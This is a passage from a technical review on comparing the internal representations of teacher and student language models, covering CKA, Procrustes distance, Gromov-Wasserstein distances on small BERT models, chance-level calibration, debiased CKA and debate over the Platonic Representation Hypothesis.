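They suggest using such maps to choose a model under a limit on computation, by starting from a good model that is too large and finding the nearest one that is small enough. This is very close to the problem of choosing a student. The map needs only one joint embedding per pair of models. The test for individual documents takes much more computation, because every repetition of the simulation requires another large matrix decomposition.

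The group's later work has moved towards models whose internal vectors are unavailable. *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* (2024) and *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space* (2024) extend the map to models that generate text. *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (2025) studies positions calculated from the models' responses, and *Data Kernel Perspective Space Performance Guarantees for Synthetic Data from Transformer Models* (2026) applies the approach to synthetic data. Comparing responses works for closed commercial models, but it cannot show whether a student's internal representations match its teacher's.

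### Matching the measure to the question

A developer who wants a student to give the same distinctions the same prominence as its teacher should use CKA or Procrustes distance, and preferably both. If CKA is high and Procrustes agreement is clearly lower, the student probably matches the teacher's largest components but misses some smaller ones. Student A illustrates the risk for safety work. A student could lose the distinction between harmless and harmful requests with almost no effect on CKA if that distinction accounts for only a small share of the variance.

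Someone who plans to train probes on the student needs to know whether it still encodes the teacher's information, even weakly. The most direct measure is a regression that predicts the teacher's vectors from the student's, scored on new texts. Reporting a separate score for each teacher component keeps the large components from masking losses in the small ones. CCA measures something similar, but it needs many more texts than dimensions and can reach 1 even when a narrow student has lost half of what the teacher represents.

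Mutual nearest neighbours is the natural choice for search and recommendation, where it matters which documents come up together. It also suits comparisons in which the scale of distances has no clear meaning. RSA is useful when the researcher has a particular distance in mind or wants to compare models with brain recordings. Data kernels are worth the extra effort when the aim is to find the texts affected by a change, such as removing a subject from a student's training data.

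Distances such as IGW do not require paired texts. Debiased versions of CKA partly correct for width and sample size. Stitching two models together tests whether one can use the other's vectors.

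## Comparing whole distributions of embeddings: BERT-base and 23 smaller models

Every measure in the previous section requires knowing which student vector corresponds to which teacher vector. Optimal transport, a branch of mathematics, doesn't need this information. It treats a model's n vectors as a cloud of points, each with a mass of 1/n, and measures the least effort needed to move one cloud onto another. Dandapanthula and colleagues used an extension of it to compare BERT-base, the standard twelve-layer version of BERT, with 23 smaller models. They posted their paper in December 2025 and revised it in October 2026.

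### From optimal transport to Gromov-Wasserstein

A transport plan is a table π with n rows and n columns, in which πᵢⱼ is the mass that goes from teacher point xᵢ to student point yⱼ. Every row and every column must add up to 1/n, so that all the mass leaves the first cloud and fills the second. If the cost of moving a unit of mass is the square of the distance it travels, the cheapest plan gives the 2-Wasserstein distance:

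W² = min over π of Σᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖²

Moving the points 0 and 10 to 1 and 9, for example, gives a mean squared distance of 1 if each point goes to the nearer target and 81 if each goes to the farther one, so W = 1.

This distance has the same weakness as subtracting one matrix from the other. It needs models of equal width with shared axes.

The Gromov-Wasserstein (GW) distance compares relations within each cloud instead. Suppose a plan sends xᵢ to yⱼ and xₖ to yₗ. The plan is a good one if xᵢ and xₖ are about as similar in the teacher as yⱼ and yₗ are in the student. The inner product version, IGW, uses inner products as the measure of similarity:

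IGW² = min over π of Σᵢⱼₖₗ πᵢⱼ πₖₗ (xᵢ · xₖ − yⱼ · yₗ)²

No term multiplies a teacher vector by a student vector, so the two models' vectors can have different widths. According to Gong, Rioux and Goldfeld (2026), in *Sliced Inner Product Gromov-Wasserstein Distances*, rotating or reflecting a cloud leaves the IGW distance unchanged, but shifting a cloud can change it. The distance is zero only if a rotation or reflection carries one cloud exactly onto the other.

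Multiplying out the square in the IGW cost gives ‖M‖² + ‖M′‖² − 2‖S‖² for any plan π, where M = Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ/n depends only on the teacher, M′ = Σⱼ yⱼyⱼᵀ/n only on the student, and S = Σᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ xᵢyⱼᵀ depends on the plan. If the plan matches every text with itself, then S = XᵀY/n, and for centred data ‖XᵀY‖² is the numerator of CKA. CKA therefore measures agreement under the true pairing of texts, while IGW uses whichever pairing makes the agreement largest.

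### A formula for Gaussian clouds

Finding the best plan is hard in general because the quantity being minimized includes products of entries of π, so a search can get stuck on a plan that is only locally best. Estimates from samples also converge very slowly in high dimensions. Dandapanthula and colleagues avoid the search by replacing each cloud with a Gaussian (a multidimensional bell curve) that has the same mean and covariance.

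Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of the teacher's covariance matrix, which are the variances of its principal components, and let μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … be the student's. If both Gaussians have mean zero, the best plan matches components by rank, the largest with the largest and so on down. Each matched pair can correlate perfectly, which brings ‖S‖² to its highest possible value, Σₖ λₖμₖ. The cost is then

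IGW² = Σₖ λₖ² + Σₖ μₖ² − 2Σₖ λₖμₖ = Σₖ (λₖ − μₖ)²

The distance between two centred Gaussians is thus the Euclidean distance between their ordered lists of eigenvalues. A narrower student's list is padded with zeros, so each teacher component beyond the student's width adds λₖ² to the squared distance. In *Entropic Gromov-Wasserstein between Gaussian Distributions*, Le and colleagues (2021) obtained the same expression as the limit of a smoothed version of the problem. In *Gromov-Wasserstein Distances between Gaussian Distributions*, Salmona, Delon and Desolneux (2021) found a similar solution for the version of GW based on squared distances, provided the plan is Gaussian. Their solution matches the principal components of the two clouds linearly.

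Embeddings seldom have mean zero. Dandapanthula and colleagues keep the means, on the grounds that the position of the origin may be informative, and this makes the problem harder. The rotation that best aligns the components may be a poor one for the means, so no simple formula covers every case. The paper instead proves an upper and a lower bound. Let m and m′ be the two means, let aₖ be the size of m along the teacher's k-th component multiplied by √λₖ, and let bₖ be the same quantity for the student. After some rearrangement, the bounds are

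D + 2(‖a‖ − ‖b‖)² ≤ IGW² ≤ D + 2‖a − b‖², where D = Σₖ (λₖ − μₖ)² + (‖m‖² − ‖m′‖²)²

The lower bound combines the best alignment of the components with the best alignment of the means, even if no single rotation achieves both. The upper bound comes from the rotation that matches components by rank. The bounds are equal when the lists a and b are proportional, and in particular when either mean is zero.

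The means can easily dominate the result. In one dimension, where the bounds always coincide, two bell curves with variance 1 and means 0 and 5 are 26 apart, although they have the same shape.

Replacing the clouds with Gaussians can shrink the distance between them but never increase it. The revised paper proves this, whereas the first version had the inequality the other way. For example, if half the points of one cloud lie at −1 and half at 1, and another cloud follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the Gaussian formula gives a distance of 0, but the true IGW distance is about 0.85. A large Gaussian distance is therefore evidence that two models' embeddings differ in shape or scale, but a small one does not rule out differences that the mean and covariance do not capture.

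### The experiment with 23 small BERTs

BERT-base has twelve layers, a width of 768 and 110.1 million parameters. The 23 smaller models cover the remaining combinations of six depths (2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 layers) and four widths (128, 256, 512 and 768). The smallest has 4.4 million parameters, and the largest, with ten layers and a width of 768, has 95.9 million.

Dandapanthula and colleagues ran all the models on 1,000 Amazon reviews and on 1,000 articles from AG News, a collection of news stories from more than 2,000 outlets. For each model and dataset they then took the following steps:

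1. Pad the vectors with zeros to 768 dimensions, which does not affect IGW.
2. Compute the mean and the 768 × 768 covariance matrix, and add 10⁻⁶ to each diagonal entry for numerical stability. The addition raises all eigenvalues equally and so cancels out of λₖ − μₖ.
3. Calculate the two bounds on the distance to BERT-base.
4. Lower the upper bound by searching over rotations with gradient descent, for at most 50 steps. Every rotation gives a valid upper bound on the distance between the Gaussians, so stopping early is safe.

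A comparison took at most 6.2 seconds on an ordinary processor, which is a real advantage over solving the full GW problem.

To check the Gaussian assumption, the researchers projected BERT-base's embeddings onto their first two principal components and measured the 2-Wasserstein distance between these points and a fitted Gaussian. They used two dimensions because 1,000 samples are too few to estimate a Wasserstein distance in 768. The distance was 0.458 for the Amazon reviews and 0.655 for AG News, and the plots look roughly Gaussian. The check is weak because it covers only 2 of the 768 dimensions and only the largest model. The distances are also hard to judge without the spread of the points or the distance that 1,000 draws from a true Gaussian would give.

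Some of the small models were almost as close to BERT-base as models much larger than them. The gap between the bounds was usually narrow enough to compare models. The researchers also compared the IGW distances with CKA scores. Since CKA rises with similarity and IGW falls, agreement between them would produce a strong negative correlation. Across the 23 models, the correlation was −0.504 (p = 0.014) on one dataset and −0.198 (p = 0.365) on the other.

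A correlation of −0.504 means that one measure accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other, and −0.198 means about 4%. Both estimates are also imprecise because there are only 23 models. The usual 95% confidence intervals are roughly −0.76 to −0.12 and −0.56 to 0.23. These results give little support for using IGW as a substitute for CKA, which the first version of the paper suggested. The revised version calls the two measures complementary, which fits the numbers better but does not settle which one to trust when they disagree about a student.

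### Whether the small models were distilled

The evidence indicates that the small models had not yet been distilled when they were published, although Dandapanthula and colleagues call them distillations of BERT-base. *Well-Read Students Learn Better* (Turc, Chang and colleagues, 2019), a paper about distillation, describes the Google project that the models come from.

The paper's method has three stages. A small model first learns from plain text (English Wikipedia and a collection of books) by filling in masked words and judging whether one sentence follows another, as BERT did. It then learns to reproduce a large teacher model's answers on a particular task, such as classifying reviews. An optional third stage trains it on correct answers for the task. Turc and colleagues describe the 24 models they promised to release as "pre-trained", their term for the first stage.

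Google's release notes, *Smaller BERT Models* (2020), support this. They attribute the models to the "standard BERT recipe", including its training objective, and recommend distillation as something users can do afterwards. Google's *BERT Miniatures*, the download page for one of the models, repeats the description. Even in the second stage, the teacher in the study of all 24 sizes was BERT-Large, which has 24 layers and 340 million parameters. BERT-base was the teacher only for some six-layer students in a separate comparison.

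The confusion is common. Wolfram's software catalogue entry, *Pre-trained Distilled BERT Trained on BookCorpus and English Wikipedia Data*, describes all 24 models as distilled from the original BERT. *Mini BERT models*, a collection of converted copies, notes that it is "not clear" whether the models were distilled. The paper and the release notes should carry more weight because they come from the people who trained the models.

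The experiment therefore compares models of different sizes that learned independently from the same kind of text. It cannot show how well distillation preserves a teacher's representations, because BERT-base taught none of these models. That limitation does not affect the mathematics. The results do suggest that a small model can come fairly close to BERT-base by this measure without learning from it.

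This makes the 23 models useful as a control group. If a student distilled from BERT-base is no closer to it than an independently trained model of the same shape, distillation has shown no benefit on this measure. The natural comparison for DistilBERT, a distilled student with six layers and a width of 768, is the small BERT of the same shape. This comparison would not perfectly isolate the effect of distillation, because DistilBERT also started with layers copied from its teacher.

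The 24th model in Google's release would also help. Google trained it at the same size and under the same regime as the original BERT-base, so the distance between the two would show how far apart separate training runs end up. Without that reference, a distance of, say, 10 between BERT-base and a small model is hard to interpret.

### Testing the distance on four texts

IGW can detect that a student has fewer dimensions than its teacher, but not which distinction between texts the student has kept. For the four texts from the previous section, praise and criticism of a football team and of a bank, the teacher's covariance has eigenvalues 9 (topic) and 1 (tone). Multiplying the students' vectors by 3 gives 3, 3, −3, −3 for student A, which separates the texts by topic, and 3, −3, 3, −3 for student B, which separates them by tone. Each student then has a single eigenvalue of 9, so the distance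 from the teacher is √((9 − 9)² + (1 − 0)²) = 1 in both cases.

Student A kept topic, the teacher's main distinction, and student B lost it. IGW gives both students the same score because the plan for student B matches the teacher's topic axis with the student's tone axis. Dropping the Gaussian approximation would not change this. Each student's cloud has two points at 3 and two at −3, so any measure that ignores the pairing must score both students the same.

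When the pairing is known, the remedy is to keep the IGW cost but fix the transport plan so that each text is matched to itself. The cost is then ‖K − L‖²/n², the average squared difference between corresponding entries of the two models' inner-product matrices. Computing it requires no search over plans and no Gaussian assumption.

| Student (all centred) | IGW | Same cost, true pairing | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
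| Exact copy of the teacher | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A (topic only), vectors × 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.994 |
| B (tone only), vectors × 3 | 1 | 12.0 | 0.110 |
| A at its original scale | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0.994 |
| Every text at the origin | 9.1 | 9.1 | Undefined |
| Copy of the teacher, vectors × 2 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 1 |

The lower half of the table shows a separate problem that fixing the pairing does not solve. A student that copies the teacher perfectly but doubles the length of every vector is three times as far from the teacher as a student that maps every text to the zero vector. This is because doubling the vectors multiplies every eigenvalue by four.

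This matters for the BERT comparison because vector length probably varies with width. BERT's last layer ends with a normalisation step that, apart from learned adjustments, gives the coordinates of each token's vector a similar size. A vector's squared length therefore grows roughly in proportion to its number of coordinates, so vectors from a model of width 128 would tend to have about a sixth of the squared length of BERT-base's. This difference alone would account for some of the model's distance from BERT-base. Dandapanthula and colleagues regard scale as potentially informative, which is reasonable for applications that use raw inner products, such as some search systems. For choosing a student, it would be safer to divide each centred cloud by the square root of its total variance first, and to report the difference in scale separately.

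Like CKA, IGW also gives more weight to large components, because it squares the differences between eigenvalues. Consider a teacher with one component of variance 100 and 700 components of variance 0.1. The small components make up 41% of the total variance. A student that dropped all 700 would be at a distance of √(700 × 0.01), or about 2.6. A student that kept everything but had a variance of 103 in the first component would be at a distance of 3, so it would rank lower. This may partly explain why some very small BERTs scored almost as well as larger ones. A narrow model can reproduce the few largest variances, and the rest hardly affect the distance.

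Shuffling the texts does not change the IGW distance, so this usual method of getting a chance baseline for paired scores does not work for IGW.

### Estimating 768 variances from 1,000 texts

A covariance matrix for 768 dimensions has 295,296 distinct entries, but each dataset in the experiment has only 1,000 texts. With so few samples, the largest eigenvalues tend to come out too large and the smallest too small. For example, 1,000 samples from a 768-dimensional Gaussian with a variance of 1 in every direction would give eigenvalues from about 0.02 to about 3.5. With 128 dimensions, they would range from about 0.4 to 1.8. The distortion is therefore stronger for wider models, so it does not cancel when BERT-base is compared with a narrow one.

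The practical effect is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Embeddings usually have a few components with much more variance than the rest, and those components determine most of the distance. For a Gaussian cloud, the standard error of a dominant variance estimated from 1,000 samples is about 4.5%. That could still reorder students whose distances are close. Splitting the texts in half and computing the distance between BERT-base's embeddings of the two halves would give a noise threshold, and smaller differences between students could be treated as noise. Repeating the ranking on fresh samples would test more directly whether the order holds.

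Gong and colleagues propose a version of IGW that needs fewer samples. It projects both clouds onto many random lines and averages the squared IGW distance along them. On a line, the best plan can be found by sorting both sets of points and matching them in the same order or in reverse order, whichever agrees better. An outer search over rotations ensures that rotating a cloud does not affect the result.

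For distributions without very heavy tails, the expected error of this sliced distance shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4) at any width. For a class of distributions that includes Gaussians, it shrinks almost as fast as n^(−1/2). The method does not need the Gaussian approximation, so it could detect differences beyond the mean and covariance. It still ignores the pairing, so it would give students A and B the same score.

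### When an unpaired comparison is the right one

A developer who has both the teacher and its student can run the same texts through each, and would gain little by ignoring which embeddings came from the same text. IGW is more useful when the two models have processed different texts. For example, a company might have kept embeddings from an old model but deleted the documents for privacy reasons, or two organisations might be willing to share covariance matrices but not their data. IGW can show whether the two clouds of embeddings have similar proportions, although differences between the texts will also affect the result.

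Sometimes researchers want to find the pairing itself, as in aligning words across languages, which Gong and colleagues mention as one application of IGW. The plan then matters more than the distance, and the Gaussian shortcut is of limited use because it matches components only by the size of their variance. With a teacher and student, the correct pairing is already known, so researchers could solve the full GW problem without it and then count how many texts the plan matches to themselves. A high share would be much stronger evidence of a common structure than a small distance.

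Dandapanthula and colleagues also tried IGW on a task with no natural pairing, grouping people by what they write. They created 120 artificial users with 400 texts each, 40 users for each of three interests: science, news and entertainment. Clustering the users by the eigenvalues of their embeddings' covariance recovered the three groups perfectly in ten repeated trials, but clustering by the average embedding did equally well when one model embedded all the texts. The eigenvalues were more useful in a variant where each user's texts went at random through one of two models, with widths of 384 and 768. Unlike average embeddings, eigenvalues can be compared between the two models, and the clusters still matched the users' interests almost perfectly.

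## How width, depth and chance inflate similarity scores

Most paired measures give unrelated models a score above zero, as the four texts about the football team and the bank illustrate. Student A splits them by topic and has a CKA of 0.994 with the teacher. If a researcher randomly reassigns student A's four vectors to the texts, three pairings are equally likely. The texts may be paired by topic again (CKA 0.994), by tone (0.110), or with praise of the team alongside criticism of the bank (0). The average is 0.37, although the shuffled vectors carry no information about the texts. Student B's CKA of 0.110 is therefore below the chance average. Mutual nearest neighbours with k = 1 gives scores of 1, 0 and 0 for the same three pairings, an average of 0.33.

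Larger datasets bring these chance levels down. For CKA and some related measures, wider models push them back up.

### Width

A rough calculation gives the size of the effect. Let every coordinate of both models' vectors be an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1, so that the models are unrelated and their vectors spread evenly in all directions. There are n texts, and the widths are d and d′. The matrix YᵀX in the numerator of CKA has d × d′ entries, each a sum of n products with random signs. The products mostly cancel, but the square of their sum still averages n, so ‖YᵀX‖² is about ndd′. In the denominator, XᵀX has d diagonal entries of about n each, whose squares add up to dn², and about d² other entries whose squares average n. Hence ‖XᵀX‖² is about nd(n + d), and the same reasoning applies to YᵀY. Dividing gives

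chance CKA ≈ √( d/(n + d) · d′/(n + d′) )

Two unrelated models of equal width d score d/(n + d) on n texts, or roughly d/n when there are many more texts than dimensions. Gröger and colleagues also derive a score that grows with the ratio of width to sample size. With 1,000 texts, a 768-wide teacher and an unrelated 768-wide model score 768/1768, or about 0.43. The same teacher and an unrelated 128-wide model score √(0.434 × 0.113), or about 0.22.

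| Width of the unrelated model | Chance CKA with a 768-wide teacher, 1,000 texts | The same, 10,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 256 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 512 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| 768 | 0.43 | 0.07 |

These are the widths of the small BERT models, and that comparison used 1,000 texts. In a ranking by raw CKA, a wide student can score 0.2 higher than a narrow one even when neither has any real similarity to the teacher. Two unrelated models with 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.80.

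Real embeddings are less evenly spread, so their chance levels are lower. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the average CKA over all possible shuffles:

average shuffled CKA = √(PR(X) · PR(Y)) / (n − 1), where PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

PR is the participation ratio, the number of directions over which a model's variance is effectively spread. It is 1 if a single component has all the variance and rises as the variance is shared more evenly among components. In the four-text example, the teacher's participation ratio is 40²/(36² + 4²) = 1.22 and student A's is 1, which gives a chance level of √1.22/3 = 0.37, as before. If the variance of a 768-wide model were effectively spread over 30 directions, its chance level with a similar model on 1,000 texts would be 0.03. Researchers can calculate each model's participation ratio separately to see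 whether width is a serious problem.

The formula also explains why adding random noise to a model's averaged vectors raised its raw CKA with another model in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*. Noise spreads variance over more directions, which raises the participation ratio and therefore the chance level. A student with noisier representations could thus get a higher raw CKA score than one with cleaner representations.

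Mutual nearest neighbours has a much lower chance level that does not depend on width. If a text's k neighbours in the teacher and in the student are drawn independently at random from the other n − 1 texts, each teacher neighbour has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being a student neighbour. For k = 10 and 1,000 texts, that is about 0.01. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, the chance level of Procrustes similarity rose with width, as CKA's did. RSA's stayed near zero, SVCCA's hardly changed, and PWCCA's approached the maximum score once the width reached the number of texts.

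Width inflates the scores of related models too. Gröger and colleagues construct pairs of equally wide models with a known amount of shared signal and prove that their measured CKA approaches 1 as the width grows, whatever the true value. In their construction, the measured score is approximately c + (1 − c) × the true score, where c = d/(n + d) is the chance level for models of width d compared on n texts. With a true CKA of 0.25 and 1,000 texts, two 768-wide models would score about 0.58 and two 128-wide models about 0.34.

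### Searching over layers

Reporting the best of many layer pairs inflates similarity scores further, especially for deeper students. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum of M chance scores is at most μ + 3σ√(ln M), where μ is the average chance score and σ describes how much the scores vary. They also simulated pairs of unrelated models with 2 to 128 layers each, and the best raw CKA rose with the number of layers.

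The logarithm makes this growth slow, and σ is small with a thousand texts. For the debiased version of CKA described below, the formula of Shi and colleagues gives chance scores a standard deviation of √(2/(n(n − 3))) for n texts, or about 0.0014 for 1,000. The highest of 144 independent scores, one for each pair of layers in two twelve-layer models, would be only about 0.004 above the average. With 100 texts, it would be about 0.04 above.

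The greater risk is that layers differ in their participation ratios and therefore in their chance levels. Searching by raw CKA therefore tends to select layers whose variance is widely spread, whether or not they correspond. Deeper models are usually also wider, so the effects of depth and width tend to raise the scores of the same students.

### Null calibration

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any similarity measure with a known maximum. It uses shuffling to find the chance level for the models and texts at hand, with no assumption about how the vectors are distributed:

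1. Compute the score s with the correct pairing of texts.
2. Shuffle the rows of the student's matrix, so that each teacher vector has a random partner, and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Sort all the scores, including s. The threshold τ is the score at the 95th percentile (the 191st of 201 if there were 200 shuffles).
4. Report max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0) for a measure with a maximum of 1. A score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1.

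The p-value for the hypothesis that the models are unrelated is the fraction of all scores, including both the observed score s and the scores from the shuffles, that are at least as high as s. With 200 shuffles, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/201, because s itself is always counted.

The correction can change how students rank by similarity to the teacher. Suppose that a 768-wide student has a raw CKA of 0.60 with the teacher, a 128-wide student has 0.55, and all the vectors are evenly spread. Subtracting chance levels of 0.43 and 0.22 and rescaling gives about 0.29 for the wide student and 0.42 for the narrow one. The division by 1 − τ matters because it reverses the inflation c + (1 − c) × the true score. For the two 768-wide models above, (0.58 − 0.43)/(1 − 0.43) gives roughly the true score of 0.25.

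If the researcher reports the maximum score over layers, each shuffled run must repeat the whole search. It applies one shuffle to all of the student's layers, recomputes the score for every layer pair and records the highest. The threshold is the 95th percentile of these maxima. In the simulations, calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum still produced scores that rose with depth.

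Calibration adds little computation for CKA or nearest neighbours, because shuffling only relabels similarities the researcher has already computed. Gröger and colleagues needed 20 milliseconds per layer pair for 200 shuffles of linear CKA on an old graphics card. The method assumes that the texts are interchangeable, so if a dataset contains many passages from each of a few books, the shuffles have to preserve those groups.

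A positive calibrated score is also weak evidence about distillation. It shows only that two models are more alike than they would be if their texts were unrelated, which should be true of almost any two competent language models. Researchers still need controls such as the small BERTs.

### Debiased CKA

CKA can also be corrected directly. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) explains that the inflation comes from comparing each text with itself. The diagonal entries of K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ are the squared lengths of the vectors, which are positive in every model, so their products always add to the score. With 1,000 evenly spread vectors of width 768, each diagonal entry is about 768, while the others are typically about 28 in size with random signs. Only one entry in a thousand is on the diagonal, but these entries make up 43% of the sum of squares, which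 is exactly the chance level.

The correction sets both diagonals to zero and adjusts the centring to match. Let K̃ and L̃ be the matrices with zero diagonals, let k̃ᵢ and l̃ᵢ be the sums of their i-th rows, and let ΣK̃ and ΣL̃ be the sums of all their entries. Then

H(K, L) = [ Σᵢⱼ K̃ᵢⱼL̃ᵢⱼ + (ΣK̃)(ΣL̃)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σᵢ k̃ᵢl̃ᵢ/(n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3))

debiased CKA = H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) · H(L, L))

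Debiased CKA is 0.99, −0.41 and −0.59 for the three ways of pairing the four texts. The average is zero, and student B's score is now clearly negative. Shi and colleagues show that the average over all shuffles is zero whenever both terms under the square root are positive.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared a 1,024 × 1,024 random matrix with others of 10 to 250,000 columns. Raw CKA depended strongly on the number of columns. The approximation above gives 0.07 for 10 columns and 0.71 for 250,000. Gröger and colleagues found that calibrated raw CKA closely matched debiased CKA on artificial data, so the choice between them matters little for a single pair of layers. Debiased CKA is quicker to compute, but calibration also gives a p-value and works for Procrustes distance, nearest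 neighbours and other measures.

Debiased CKA still has some bias, because a ratio of unbiased estimates can itself be biased. Xiong and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or for squared Procrustes distance. They instead study a squared distance between the two centred similarity matrices, which does have an unbiased estimator. This distance is close to the IGW cost with the true pairing, except that they centre the data and divide each inner product by the model's width. Like the IGW cost, it changes when a student's vectors become longer.

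Recording only a sample of the neurons introduces another bias. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual debiased score can then be far too low, even if the full representations match perfectly. This bias matters mainly in neuroscience, because a researcher comparing a teacher model with its student can read every dimension of both.

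### A few very large dimensions

Neither correction helps when a few dimensions dominate the score. In a 768-wide model, for example, one dimension might have a standard deviation of 10 and the others a standard deviation of 1. The large dimension's variance is then 100, or 12% of the total. But CKA uses squared variances, and 100² is 93% of their sum. Two such models that agree perfectly on this dimension and are unrelated in the other 767 would therefore have a CKA of about 0.93.

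Shuffling gives these models a chance level of only about 0.07, so calibration would hardly change their score. The models do agree, but only on one number per text, which might reflect something as trivial as length. Comparing mutual nearest neighbours would reveal this, because a text's ten nearest neighbours depend mostly on the other 767 dimensions, and the two models would share only a few per cent of those neighbours.

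Researchers can clip extreme values or remove the largest dimensions, as one 2026 distillation study did. These choices can determine the result. Shi and colleagues compared BLOOMZ language models of 0.56 to 7.1 billion parameters with a set of vision models. At the middle layers, with extreme values clipped and the chance level subtracted, similarity tended to rise with model size, with rank correlations of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mutual nearest neighbours. Without clipping, the correlations were −1.00 and −0.92. The reversal for nearest neighbours shows that large values can affect local measures too. It would be sensible to report rankings of students both with and without the largest dimensions.

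### Do models converge as they grow?

The best-known claim that depends on such scores comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they become larger and more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. If this is right, a student could come to resemble its teacher just by being a good model, without any distillation.

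Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They passed the images through vision models and the captions through language models, then measured mutual nearest neighbours with k = 10 for the best pair of layers. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models, but the absolute level was low. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) later reran this test and reported a score of 0.135 for the vision model DINOv2 and a 3-billion-parameter language model, which means they shared between one and two neighbours out of ten on average. Chance would give 0.01.

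Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with all 204 pairings of 12 language models and 17 vision models. The models' widths ranged from about a fifth to eight times the number of samples. For each measure, the researchers correlated the language models' capability rank with their similarity to the vision models, before and after calibrating the search over layers.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
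|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After calibration, the trend toward greater similarity among more capable models weakened or disappeared in the global measures but survived almost unchanged in shared neighbours. All 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both kinds of measure. However, the distances to those neighbours did not match across models. A version of CKA that responds only to very small distances scored no better than chance for most pairs. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a narrower claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on which items are neighbours.

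*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and depends only on which items are related, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. The paper adds a global measure that does not use distances directly. A minimum spanning tree joins all n items with n − 1 links of the smallest possible total length, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. After calibration, this score also tended to rise with model size, and its rank correlation with mutual nearest neighbours was 0.968 across the 204 pairs.

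You et al. then gave shared links less weight when the two models disagreed about their length. Under a moderately strict rule, where a 10% disagreement reduces a link's weight to about 0.39, the local score fell to 39% of its original value and the global score to 35%. The trend with model size flattened as the rule became stricter. They conclude that models converge in structure, both locally and globally, but much less in geometry.

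The new score is weaker evidence for global structure than it looks, because it mostly measures the same thing as mutual nearest neighbours with k = 1. As Shi and colleagues point out, every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of those that the vision and language models shared. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but showed no clear trend with model size.

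Shi and colleagues also defend the possibility of global convergence, arguing that calibration may have removed the trend in CKA. In a search over layers, the highest score and the highest chance level can come from different layers. Suppose a middle layer scores 0.30 with a chance level of 0.05, and the last layer scores 0.25 with a chance level of 0.24. The search returns 0.30, but the same search on shuffled data returns about 0.24, so the calibrated score is only 0.08. Calibrated on its own, the middle layer would score 0.26. If the highest chance level grows faster with model size than the highest score, calibration can turn a rising trend into a falling one. Mutual nearest neighbours doesn't have this problem because its chance level is the same at every layer.

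Their experiments fit the argument. Calibrating the maximum changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85 for the first LLaMA models and from 0.89 to −0.02 for BLOOMZ. For Pythia, whose raw scores grew faster than the threshold, the correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When the researchers chose the middle or last layer in advance, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four families they tested. The correlations are fragile because two of the families had only three sizes each.

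The two groups disagree about debiased CKA. Its trend collapsed in the analysis by Gröger and colleagues, but calibration moved it by no more than 0.06 in any family tested by Shi and colleagues. The smaller change would be expected, since the measure's average chance level is already zero at every layer. One analysis ranked models from several families by capability and the other compared sizes within a family, but this difference does not obviously explain the disagreement. Global convergence is therefore an open question. For ranking students, it is safer to choose layers by relative depth beforehand and calibrate those, or to use debiased CKA. Calibrating every layer pair before taking the maximum is not reliable, because it also reversed the LLaMA trend, contrary to Shi and colleagues' prediction.

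Koepke and colleagues question the remaining evidence from shared neighbours. With only 1,024 items, two models may agree on a neighbour because the collection contains nothing closer. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap between DINOv2 and the language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable only if the number of neighbours compared (k) grew in proportion to the collection, which suggests that image and text models share broad categories but not fine distinctions. They also found that the trend levelled off for recent language models.

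Defenders of the hypothesis have answered part of this. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend continues in newer models when captions are clean and informative, although image and text models remain much less alike than two models of the same kind. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that, for one family of training methods, models trained on different kinds of data reach the same solution up to a rotation. The theorem assumes that both kinds of data depict the same world and that the training pairs relate the same states of it. Captions that leave out much of an image would not fully meet that condition.

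A teacher and student that both process text should do better on this test than an image model and a text model. Shi and colleagues measured how the overlap between two models' ten nearest neighbours changed as they enlarged a collection of captioned images from 256 to 16,384. Each doubling reduced the overlap by about a third for image–text pairs, about 14% for pairs of vision models, and less than 1% for pairs of Pythia language models trained from different random seeds. If a student's overlap with its teacher shrank quickly as the collection of texts grew, the student would share the teacher's broad groupings but not its finer ones.

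## Whether models with similar representations behave alike

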